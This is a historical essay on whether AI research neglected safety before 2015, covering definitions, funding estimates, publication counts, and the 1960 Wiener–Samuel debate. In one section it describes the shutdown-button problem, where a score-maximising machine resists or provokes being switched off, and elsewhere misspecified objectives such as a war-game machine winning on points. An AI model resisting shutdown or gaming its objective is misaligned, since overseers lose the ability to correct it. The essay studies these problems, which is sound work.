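# Whether AI research neglected safety before 2015, and what that shows about how it chose its problems

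## What counts as AI safety research and what counts as neglect

Research on AI safety tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People who know the history disagree about how much of it there was before 2015. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thinks researchers skipped the most important question their work raised. They wanted machines that could do whatever people can do, but Russell wrote in *If We Succeed* (2022) that the AI literature seldom considered what would happen if they got them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, point instead to decades of engineering progress on robust and reliable AI systems, which the recent focus on human extinction has perhaps overshadowed. Others reply that before 2015 there was nothing yet to study. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) don't make that argument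 in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, but their history partly supports it. They describe most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative, and safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The people who hold them have different research in mind, and different shortfalls.

### Two senses of AI safety

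AI safety in the broad sense is research on preventing AI systems of any kind from causing unintended harm. It includes robustness (making a system work on inputs its designers did not foresee), verification (checking or proving that a system meets its specification) and safe learning (letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage in the process). AI safety in the narrow sense is research aimed at keeping future, highly capable AI under control and directed at the right goals.

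Monitoring a robot's software counts as AI safety research in the broad sense. While the robot runs, a separate process compares its actions with what the designer intended, and intervenes or raises an alarm when they differ. This is safety research even if the robot is unintelligent, because the robot might still hit somebody. *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) cites research of this kind from 2003 and 2014.

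Work on the shut-down button is safety research in the narrow sense, and it concerned reasoning that no machine of the time was capable of. Nate Soares and colleagues studied what value a machine that maximises a score should place on letting people switch it off, and Burden and colleagues summarise the problems they found. If the machine expects 10 points from finishing its task, it will keep people away from the button when being switched off earns 3, and provoke them into pressing it when being switched off earns 20. Setting the value of being switched off at 10 doesn't help, because the machine can then try a plan that scores 20 or nothing at even odds and get itself switched off whenever the plan goes wrong, for an average of 15.

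If the robot monitor counts as safety research, such research was under way well before 2015. A definition limited to work like the shut-down problem leaves much less, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky dominate that work in Burden and colleagues' history.

In a single article, Dietterich and Horvitz, the president and a past president of the field's main professional society, described research on some risks and a lack of it on another. They listed five classes of near-term risk and wrote that researchers were already addressing four of them, including software bugs and cyberattacks, though they wanted more work done. They conceded that nobody had done formal work to deeply explore the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence as machines design better machines. They also doubted it could happen,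 given what computer scientists knew about the limits of algorithms.

Dietterich and Horvitz named one of their four risks after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. The car has a misspecified objective, a goal that differs from what people want, so that pursuing it well does harm. Dietterich and Horvitz remarked that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the same theme. The central problem of AI safety in the narrow sense therefore also appears in the broad sense, and a historian has to decide whether work on the car counts as work on both.

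The label is no guide here. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces "AI safety" to worries about superintelligence, prominent from the mid-2000s, and describes how some researchers later stretched it into an umbrella for many kinds of harm. An engineer who verified robot software in the 1990s would have had no reason to use the phrase. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that researchers today often profess one meaning and act on the other. Asked for a definition, they say the field tries to prevent harm from AI. In practice they often treat it as concerned with catastrophes from future systems, and push work on bias or privacy to the margin. (Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the inclusive definition, and draw it wider than the broad sense above, since they also count harms that people cause with AI on purpose.)

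In recent data, the number of AI safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keyword lists and then a language model to sort 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 (2.8%) as purely about safety. Including papers on AI ethics and those that mix the two raises the total to 6,442 (6.3%). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for work on safe, robust or aligned AI and kept 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest included the papers on machines that resist correction and on containing a superintelligence. The total of 383 is therefore a very misleading measure of concern about losing control of AI.

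### Three claims of neglect

The charge that AI researchers neglected safety can mean that safety research involved few people, produced few papers and received little money. It can also mean that there was little safety research compared with capability research, which aims to make AI systems perform tasks better or perform new ones. Or it can mean that there was less safety research than the evidence at the time justified.

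Both the total amount of safety research and its size relative to capability research can be measured. Once researchers define safety research, they can count papers or dollars, and critics can check the count. The total can rise while the share falls, as would happen if safety papers doubled over a decade while capability papers increased fivefold.

No count can settle whether AI safety received less attention than the evidence justified. That is a judgement, because a small amount of work can be the right amount. Hardly anyone worked on internet security in 1960, for example, and nobody blames researchers of that time for it. A critic who claims neglect has to say what people could have known about the likelihood and size of the harm, whether useful work was possible so early, and what other work they would have had to set aside.

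The critic also needs a view about preparation time. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The right time to begin depends on when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take, and people can't say in advance how long that is.

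This is a good reply to anyone who thinks distance alone is a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that AI researchers should have started preparing in any particular year. Astronomers can calculate a date of impact, while AI researchers had no way to calculate when human-level AI would arrive. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, guessed that it would take "five to 500 years". If preparation takes thirty years, his colleagues were already late by the low figure but had centuries to spare by the high one.

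In other fields, scholars of science policy have tried to compare research with the need for it. Wallace and Rafols, in *Shaping the Agenda of a Grand Challenge*, compared research on avian influenza with what society wanted from it, and interviewed a cross-section of stakeholders. Opinions varied on how to tackle the problem, even though people could point to the outbreaks of 2003. Before 2015, the case for AI safety research in the narrow sense rested on arguments about machines that nobody had built. The rapid progress of AI after 2015 can't stand in for those arguments, because it doesn't show that a researcher in 1995 had grounds to expect it.

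Much of the disagreement arises because people answer one charge with the rebuttal to another. Decades of work on reliable systems rebut the claim that there was no safety research, but they don't answer Russell's complaint, which concerns the consequences of general-purpose AI. However, his remark that the literature seldom considered success only describes how little was written on the subject, and it needs a further argument, such as the asteroid argument, to become a criticism.

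### How a field gets its agenda

A research agenda is the set of problems a field treats as worth funding, publishing and teaching. It results from many smaller decisions, most of which researchers make about each other.

*Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?* (Schimank, 2025) describes how researchers acquire a taste for certain questions and methods while they are still students, along with skills that make it easier to stay with those questions than to leave them. The paper is about German professors, but Schimank thinks much of the account holds for other Western countries. Textbooks help form these tastes. The textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig is used at 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries, according to its own website, whose count Time magazine repeats. If a book that widely used leaves out a topic, many students may never meet it in class.

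Supervisors also influence what students study. David Krueger went to Montreal in 2013 to study neural networks, already worried about where AI was heading. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that his colleagues mostly hadn't thought about whether AI might lead to human extinction. When newspapers began covering the subject, Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, attributed the alarm to people reading too much science fiction. Krueger argued back in an email thread that ran to 66 replies. This is one man's memory of one laboratory, and Bengio soon softened his view, but a student with less conviction would probably have chosen another topic.

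Once trained, researchers work among colleagues who broadly agree on which questions matter and how hard each one is. They gain more reputation by answering important questions, but these tend to be difficult, and work on them may yield nothing. The same colleagues review papers for conferences and journals, sit on hiring committees and referee grant proposals. Schimank adds that they are quick to associate a researcher with one kind of work and slow to trust that person with anything else.

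Funders therefore exert much of their influence through peers. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed the evidence on how this affects the content of research and found that grant panels favour mainstream, low-risk and applied topics. Researchers who expect this adjust their plans before they apply, and some start new lines of work by quietly diverting money from an existing grant. Only a few studies trace changes of topic, mostly through interviews with researchers, and Gläser and Laudel stress how little is known. They also found that panels can pick out exceptional work when a funding programme sets them up to look for it. Heinze and Münch (2016), in *Editors' Introduction*, add that scientists accept a new idea only if they can connect it to what they already know.

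These findings are about science in general and may not apply to AI. If they do, a proposal before 2015 to study the control of machines nobody could yet build would have had poor prospects whatever its merits, because such work was risky, far from any application, and connected to few existing results. Low funding is therefore weak evidence that experts had weighed the problem and found it unimportant.

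AI researchers also rely heavily on shared benchmarks, which are fixed tests that let anyone compare systems by score. In 2009 Krueger, then an undergraduate, heard a professor describe neural networks and then repeat the conventional wisdom that they don't work. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto won the most competitive contest in image recognition by an unprecedented margin with a neural network named AlexNet. Competition soon grew to join the handful of groups that had been working on such networks, but safety research in the narrow sense had no comparable benchmark.

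Professional societies run conferences and journals, and occasionally ask their members to think about where the field is going. The main one is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its president signed the open letter on robust and beneficial AI that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, announced on 11 January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Other signatories included the editor of a leading journal, both of the textbook's authors and the heads of several industrial laboratories. Many of the people who influenced the field's agenda had therefore signed. In the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they described AI up to then as having "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose".

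### AI research from 1956 to 2016

AI has been a discipline since 1956, as Russell told CNN (2023). A 1955 proposal aimed to get computers to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", a phrase Eric Horvitz quotes in *AI, People, and Society*. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would, in the foreseeable future, handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

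In AI's first decades, most researchers worked on what people now call symbolic AI. They wrote facts and rules as logical statements and programmed computers to draw inferences from them, or they had the computer search through possible sequences of moves, as in chess. People had written the rules, so at least in principle someone could read them and see why a program had done what it did.

The expert systems of the 1980s applied this approach to practical work, using rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. Hand-written rules handled the uncertainty of real observations badly, so researchers turned increasingly to probability theory. Commercial disappointment with expert systems helped bring on an AI winter, a period when funding and interest in AI decline after results fall short of promises, as had happened in the 1970s.

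According to the open letter, from about the mid-1990s researchers organised their work around intelligent agents, systems that perceive an environment and act in it, and relied increasingly on statistical learning. In statistical learning, the programmer supplies data and a measure of success instead of writing the rule, and the program finds a rule that scores well. Russell calls this division of labour, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest, the standard model of AI. It makes misspecified objectives an everyday engineering problem, though the systems of the period did narrow jobs, such as filtering spam or spotting credit card fraud, and could do only limited harm.

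AlexNet's win in 2012 began the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. Image recognition improved sharply, and within a few years neural networks were playing most Atari video games at human level. People had not written the rules inside these networks and could not easily read them. In 2014, while these results were appearing, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine far cleverer than people might escape their control. The open letter followed in January 2015.

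The second part of Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer* dates AI safety's arrival in mainstream machine learning to 2016. That year a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on the subject, and Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper's list of problems included side effects, which are harmful changes an agent makes to its surroundings while achieving its assigned goal, and safe exploration, which means trying new actions without causing damage. Both problems could arise in a household robot or in a machine far more capable than any that existed in 2016.

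## Funding and paper counts before and after 2015

Sebastian Farquhar estimates in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) that the world spent about $1.75 million on AI safety in the narrow sense in 2014, the year before the open letter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Bostrom worked, did almost all of the work that year. By Farquhar's estimate, spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.6 million in 2016.

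### How Farquhar added up the money

Farquhar counted organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, meaning the risk that they wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He included projects that were self-described AI safety work or that people in the field pointed him to. When an organisation also did other work, he estimated the safety portion from its list of projects.

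Farquhar tried to enter money in the year people spent it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded the grants that followed the open letter, but universities take months to process a grant, so he assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. He had to guess how much companies spent. He talked to researchers inside and outside the firms about how much time went to safety, and costed each full-time researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

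His figures break down as follows, in millions of dollars.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| FHI, including its strategy centre | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

The company figures are very rough. The 2015 total includes $150,000 for OpenAI, whose founders only announced it that December. The company figures also overstate how much the research itself grew. Several researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in this period, and Farquhar estimated that someone on meagre non-profit funding could cost about ten times as much after such a move, regardless of their output.

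The 2014 column has only two entries and is probably more reliable. FHI worked mostly on strategy, such as how advanced AI might arrive and what people should do about it, and did a little technical research. That leaves around $1 million for technical research on controlling highly capable AI, nearly all of it at MIRI.

Farquhar's estimate covers people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety. He deliberately excluded computer scientists who verified software or designed control systems for other reasons, even if their results might one day help to control advanced AI. He thought the relevance of such work was too hard to judge and its budgets too hard to find. His estimate therefore doesn't measure how much safety research, in the broad sense, was going on.

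### Safety spending beside one American funder

The $1.75 million spent worldwide on AI safety in the narrow sense was small compared with the budget of a single division of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that pays for much of American university research. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* lists $184.87 million in spending by the NSF's division for information and intelligent systems in the 2014 fiscal year. Safety spending equalled 0.95% of that amount. The division's budget grew by $8.6 million in the same year, nearly five times the safety total.

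As an estimate of safety's share of AI research, 0.95% is too high in one respect, because a single division stands in for the whole field. The calculation ignores American military funding, all other governments and everything companies spent. AI Impacts cites an estimate that investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, after growth of around 50% a year. Working backwards gives something over $2 billion for 2014, and adding that to the NSF budget pushes safety's share below 0.1%. (This is too harsh, since much of the money went into products for fields like advertising and health care.)

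In other respects the ratio is too low, because AI was only one of the division's three programmes, alongside work on how people use computers and on managing information. If each programme received a third of the money, as Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick assumed in 2014, the AI programme had about $62 million and safety spending equalled 2.8% of that.

The ratio is also too low because Farquhar left out safety work under other names, which could matter a lot because the total is so small. If 3% of the $62 million paid for verification, robustness or safe learning, that $1.85 million alone would be enough to double the world's safety spending. An error like this makes the comparison useless for AI safety in the broad sense. It matters much less for the narrow sense, because few people worked on controlling superintelligent machines in 2014 and they generally knew of one another.

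By 2016 Farquhar's total had reached 3.4% of the same division's budget. Safety spending nearly quadrupled in two years, while the NSF budget rose by about 5%.

### Money and staff since 2016

The main funders made about $111 million in grants in 2024 to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, more than sixty times Farquhar's figure for 2014. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because Farquhar added up organisations' spending rather than grants. The 2024 total also leaves out the salaries of safety teams at AI companies. A rough calculation for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, put those teams' cost at $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

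The money still came from few sources. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $63.6 million of the $111 million. The NSF contributed about $10 million through a programme on the safety of learning systems, and some of that also came from Open Philanthropy. Even so, this one programme was now spending nearly six times as much in a year as the whole narrow field had spent in 2014. Most of the rest of the money did not go through the grant panels that fund ordinary computer science, so it is poor evidence of how the field ranks the problem.

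Staff numbers have grown even more sharply at the companies. At the end of 2016, AI Impacts put DeepMind's technical safety group at three or four full-time researchers, with perhaps one each at OpenAI and Google Brain. MIRI, still the largest group, had seven research fellows. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) estimated that about 300 safety researchers worked at large AI laboratories, up from fewer than 100 in the previous year's report. Such a steep rise in one year may partly reflect better counting.

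Another way to estimate the workforce is to count authors. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had published at least one paper purely about safety at twelve conferences from 2020 into 2025, using a definition that covers much of the broad sense. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper. Many of the others were presumably students on a first project, or researchers who worked on safety once and went back to something else. Far more people have therefore published on AI safety than specialise in it.

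### Paper counts that reach back before 2015

Papers are a better guide than money to what AI researchers chose to work on, but counting them over several decades is difficult. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made one of the longest counts. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then plotted separate curves for ethics, policy and several technical topics.

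The number of ethics papers rose steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010. There were almost no policy papers until 2018. Technical work grew strongly after 2015, but most of the growth was in interpretability, the attempt to make a system's decisions understandable to people. In 2019 there was still little work on the technical topics closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, which are stopping a machine that would resist interruption and preventing one from cheating on its measure of success.

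The query for "AI ethics" also picked up papers containing "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that is good for people, and papers that mentioned superintelligence together with risk. The ethics curve therefore includes much of the early writing on AI safety in the narrow sense, along with papers on how to give robots morals. A reader who looked only at the technical curves would miss that early safety writing.

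Old technical work is even harder to find this way. To find research on inputs that fool a classifier, Juric and colleagues searched for "adversarial examples", a phrase that researchers adopted around 2013. The search can't find a 1995 paper that describes the same weakness under another name. They also left out verification, one of the oldest branches of AI safety in the broad sense, because no query produced clean enough results. Their 90% test shows that few of the papers they found were irrelevant, but it doesn't measure how many relevant papers they missed. Some of the sharp rise in paper counts after 2015 must come from wider use of new terms.

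Their curves also show the number of papers rather than their share of all AI papers, and AI publishing as a whole was growing fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) counted papers about ethics rather than safety. Their count covers the main conferences before 2015 and adjusts for their size. They searched the titles of 110,108 conference and journal papers dating back to 1981 for 28 keywords, including "ethics", "moral", "privacy", "security" and "unemployment", and removed matches unrelated to ethics.

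In 2014 they found five matches at AAAI's conference, two at NeurIPS and none at ICML. (NeurIPS and ICML are the two largest machine learning conferences.) Those seven matches were roughly 0.6% of the about 1,200 papers that the leading conferences published that year. For all years up to 2014, their tables show nine matches at NeurIPS and two at ICML. A search of abstracts gave similarly low rates, never much above 1% at AAAI or 0.4% at NeurIPS.

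These small counts, from a list that includes words as common as "security", are good evidence that researchers at these conferences seldom wrote about the social consequences of AI, but only indirect evidence about safety. The list omits "safe", "safety", "robust" and "verification", and Prates and colleagues dropped "control" because robotics papers use it constantly in another sense. The two big robotics conferences had no matches in 2014, though collision avoidance is a standard topic there. A paper on a machine that resists being switched off could easily have gone uncounted too.

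The open letter made little difference to these titles at first. In 2017 there were eight matches at AAAI, three at NeurIPS and three at ICML. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), using later data from the same research group, noted a significant increase since 2015 but found ethics keywords still rare in titles.

### Why the recent counts disagree

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has made the largest count of recent work. Its *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024, estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety were released between 2017 and 2022. The annual number more than quadrupled over the period, but safety still made up about 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 and again put the share at about 2%.

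To get these figures, ETO staff wrote a definition of AI safety research and labelled a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote rules, many of them based on keywords, that predicted the labels reasonably well, and used the rules to train a classifier to run on all the English-language AI articles in their database. Their definition is deliberately broad and includes robustness to noisy data, explanations of a system's decisions, bias, testing and verification, as well as the alignment of AI with human intentions.

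Semafor noted that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which has an obvious interest in showing that safety needs more attention. But ETO defined safety research broadly, which tends to raise the count, so its staff probably weren't trying to get a low number.

A 2026 dataset shows a much steeper trend. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 on at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, a third large machine learning conference. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, and general capabilities. The safety class covered work on highly capable systems and on the danger that they pursue the wrong goals.

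| Year | Safety's share | AI safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same result for 69,290 papers at ten conferences, where safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva argues that the field ignores harm to Black communities, so there is no reason to suspect Silva of trying to flatter it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because both classifications used language models from the same developer, DeepSeek, and almost the same four classes.

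Silva also ran samples through a model from another family. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged under safety or ethics, but only 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. Counting the doubtful papers would raise each year's share by one and a half to two percentage points without changing the shape of the rise.

Of the 16,042 papers in the three-conference dataset from 2019 to 2022, 114 (0.7%) are safety papers. ETO's figure for roughly the same period is higher, about 2%, mainly because ETO uses a broader definition of safety. For example, ETO counts a paper on making an image classifier cope with blurred photographs as safety research, while the conference dataset lists it under reliability.

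Silva measured how much a choice like this matters by reclassifying 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller, using a similarly broad definition, had classed as safety. Only 27% stayed in the safety class. Another 31% moved to reliability and explanation, 32% to general machine learning, and the remaining 10% to ethics. Careful researchers can therefore differ almost fourfold on how many of the same papers are about safety.

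In later years the safety share at the three conferences rises above ETO's. ETO's newest tables cover 2019 to 2024 and give no overall percentage, but their counts allow an estimate. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles of every kind, 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles. Safety was therefore about 3% of AI research articles over the six years, while the share at the three conferences was already 4.2% in 2024 and has since doubled.

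Part of this is due to averaging, since a single figure for six years doesn't show the rise at the end. The conference papers average 1.9% over the same six years, still below ETO's 3%. The two counts also cover very different kinds of research. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish new methods in machine learning, and in recent years many of their papers have been about large language models, the systems most safety researchers now study. ETO's database includes applied work from everywhere. About a tenth of it is on AI in medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and few papers in that area would count as safety research on any definition.

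The mix of countries matters as well. By ETO's numbers, safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors but only 1.5% of those with Chinese authors and 1.2% of those with Indian authors. Chinese and Indian output has grown much faster than American output, which holds down the worldwide share. (ETO's *Documentation* warns that the database leaves out research published only in Chinese, so the Chinese figure needs particular care.)

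Neither ETO's count nor the conference dataset begins before 2017, so any figure for 2014 is a guess. The leading conferences had 1,206 papers in 2014. If the share on AI safety in the narrow sense was the same as in 2019, about four of those papers were on it. The true number may well be lower, because 2019 came after the open letter and several years of new funding.

The table also makes it hard to credit the letter with today's volume of research. In 2019, four years after it appeared, the three conferences together accepted nine safety papers. The big jump came between 2023 and 2024, after chatbots built on large language models had reached the public. However, the table's classes reflect what safety researchers worked on in the 2020s. If someone took up safe exploration in 2017 because of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, their paper may now count as reliability or general machine learning.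 The 2019 count therefore probably understates the letter's influence, though the undercount would have to be very large to hide a rapid rise in safety research.

AI safety in the narrow sense was neglected in 2014, both in total and compared with capability research, and no plausible correction to the figures changes that. Even if Farquhar missed 90% of the funding, the true total would still have been less than a tenth of one NSF division's budget. Paper counts are cruder, but none suggests that Farquhar overlooked a body of work on controlling highly capable machines.

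Nobody can say the same of AI safety in the broad sense, because the paper count depends on the search terms. Prates and colleagues didn't search for "safe", and Juric and colleagues left out verification. ETO's count would have included both, but it starts in 2017. To find out how much engineers did before 2015 to make AI systems reliable, a historian will have to search for the terms those engineers used.

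## Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning and Arthur Samuel's reply

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned readers of *Science* that people might give a learning machine the wrong purpose and fail to stop it in time. Much of his evidence came from a checkers program. Four months later the program's author, Arthur Samuel of IBM, published a refutation in the same journal. So at least one leading AI researcher had heard such a warning and answered it. Funding and paper counts can't show whether AI researchers had weighed the dangers and dismissed them or had never heard of them.

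### Wiener's argument

Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began by attacking the popular belief that a machine can't be original because only what people put into it can come out. Many people concluded from that belief that a machine must always stay under its makers' control.

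Wiener's counterexample was checkers. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights are most closely associated with winning, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly beat the person who wrote it. Although the programmer had chosen the factors, the program set the weights itself, and its tactics could surprise its opponents.

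Wiener then conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but he warned that the machine could finish its task years before they did. He compared its operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who fall over because they get no feedback about the position of their limbs. Similarly, a working off switch is useless to people who don't know when to press it.

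If people cannot foresee what a machine will do or intervene once it has started, much depends on the goal they gave it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that people had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

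Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. The machine would have to learn from experience, but humanity would probably be extinct before anyone had enough experience of nuclear war. Its designers would therefore have to train it on war games, which need rules that define victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including the nation's survival. This could happen without any malfunction or malice, because the machine would have learned to score well in a game whose scoring left out survival.

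This is a misspecified objective, and Wiener's seems to be the first clear statement of the problem for learning machines. Fiction writers had described it earlier, as he readily acknowledged. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, points to a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which robots ordered to guard people from harm meddle in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In 1949 Wiener had described the danger differently, writing in a passage that Vice quotes that every degree of independence people give a machine is a degree of "possible defiance of our wishes". The danger in his 1960 war-game example is instead that the machine pursues exactly the goal its designers set.

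Wiener repeated the point in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964, weeks before his death. He said the criterion for winning had to be what people really wanted, "not a formalization of what you want".

Wiener had not dropped the older worry. In the 1960 article he also compared intelligent machines to slaves. He argued that an owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. A clever Greek slave, he wrote, must often have dominated his Roman master. He thought that as machines improved, they came closer to dominating people. This argument is different from the one about the war game, and much easier to attack.

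### Samuel's refutation

"A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He continued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people haven't put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

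This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves. Unlike a slave, a checkers program has no wishes of its own that conflict with its master's, and there is no reason to think that adjusting its weights would give it any.

Samuel's argument does not answer Wiener's war game example. The machine in that example has no will either. Its designers define victory in points, and its lesser aims follow from that definition by rules they supplied, just as Samuel describes. His account even explains how an error spreads, because if the designers leave national survival out of the score, every aim derived from the score will omit it too. Samuel used "intentions" to mean what the programmer had specified, while Wiener worried that this might not be what the programmer wanted.

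Wiener's choice of stories did not help his argument. The genie he took from the *Arabian Nights* has a vicious will and has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him. The monkey's paw and the enchanted broom of the Sorcerer's Apprentice only carry out instructions. The broom fits Wiener's argument much better, and Dietterich and Horvitz were still using it in 2015, but Samuel's reply addressed the genie.

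A defender of Samuel could say that programmers will always understand their machines well enough to notice a bad objective and correct it. Samuel came close to saying this in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He expected programs that rewrite their own rules and machines that design more powerful machines. But he argued that people would stay in control, because they would first have to show the machines how to do these things, and that would require understanding more than the machines did.

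Samuel's own program was an awkward case, since by then it beat him consistently. He explained that it had no information a person couldn't have, and that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This makes the machine's originality less mysterious, but it also supports Wiener's point about speed, because nobody can check years of analysis in the few seconds before the machine acts.

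Samuel had a stronger case about what the programs of 1960 could do. His program played only checkers, a game with fixed rules. It could not search all of the roughly 10^40 possible choices, so he had given it rules of thumb, and Wiener conceded that it was clumsy at finishing a won game. Wiener thought chess programs played a fair amateur game, but Burck reported four years later that none played much better than an advanced novice. Checkers is also a poor example of a dangerous objective. The rules define winning exactly, the programmer wants the program to win, and the worst a bad set of weights can do is lose a game. Wiener thought that simpler automata, which did not learn, were probably already in use for nuclear launch decisions, but he offered no evidence for this.

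Samuel did acknowledge one apparent exception. People might someday build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. (Burck added an estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion. At his own prices, and with his own figures for the average brain, they come to about $10 billion.)

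### Samuel's view in 1981

Two decades later, Samuel reviewed a 1952 paper by Wiener for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, found the paper level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later writings, naming the 1960 article as an example of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". The wording was deliberate, since Samuel had used nearly the same words in a draft the day before. He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified and the computer do so much good.

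Samuel had some reason to distrust Wiener as a forecaster. Wiener had expected automatic factories to arrive sooner than they did. He had also doubted that machines would soon take over the work of file clerks and librarians, but storing and processing information became the computer's main use.

The computer's good record up to 1981 is little evidence against Wiener's warning about the war game, however. It would count against him only if people had meanwhile let learning machines make decisions that nobody could reverse. Neither draft mentions the war game or the bottle factory. In the 1952 paper, Wiener denied that machines threatened people through any independent will and wrote that the danger lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel commented that this was still true, but a badly chosen score in a war game is an example of that danger.

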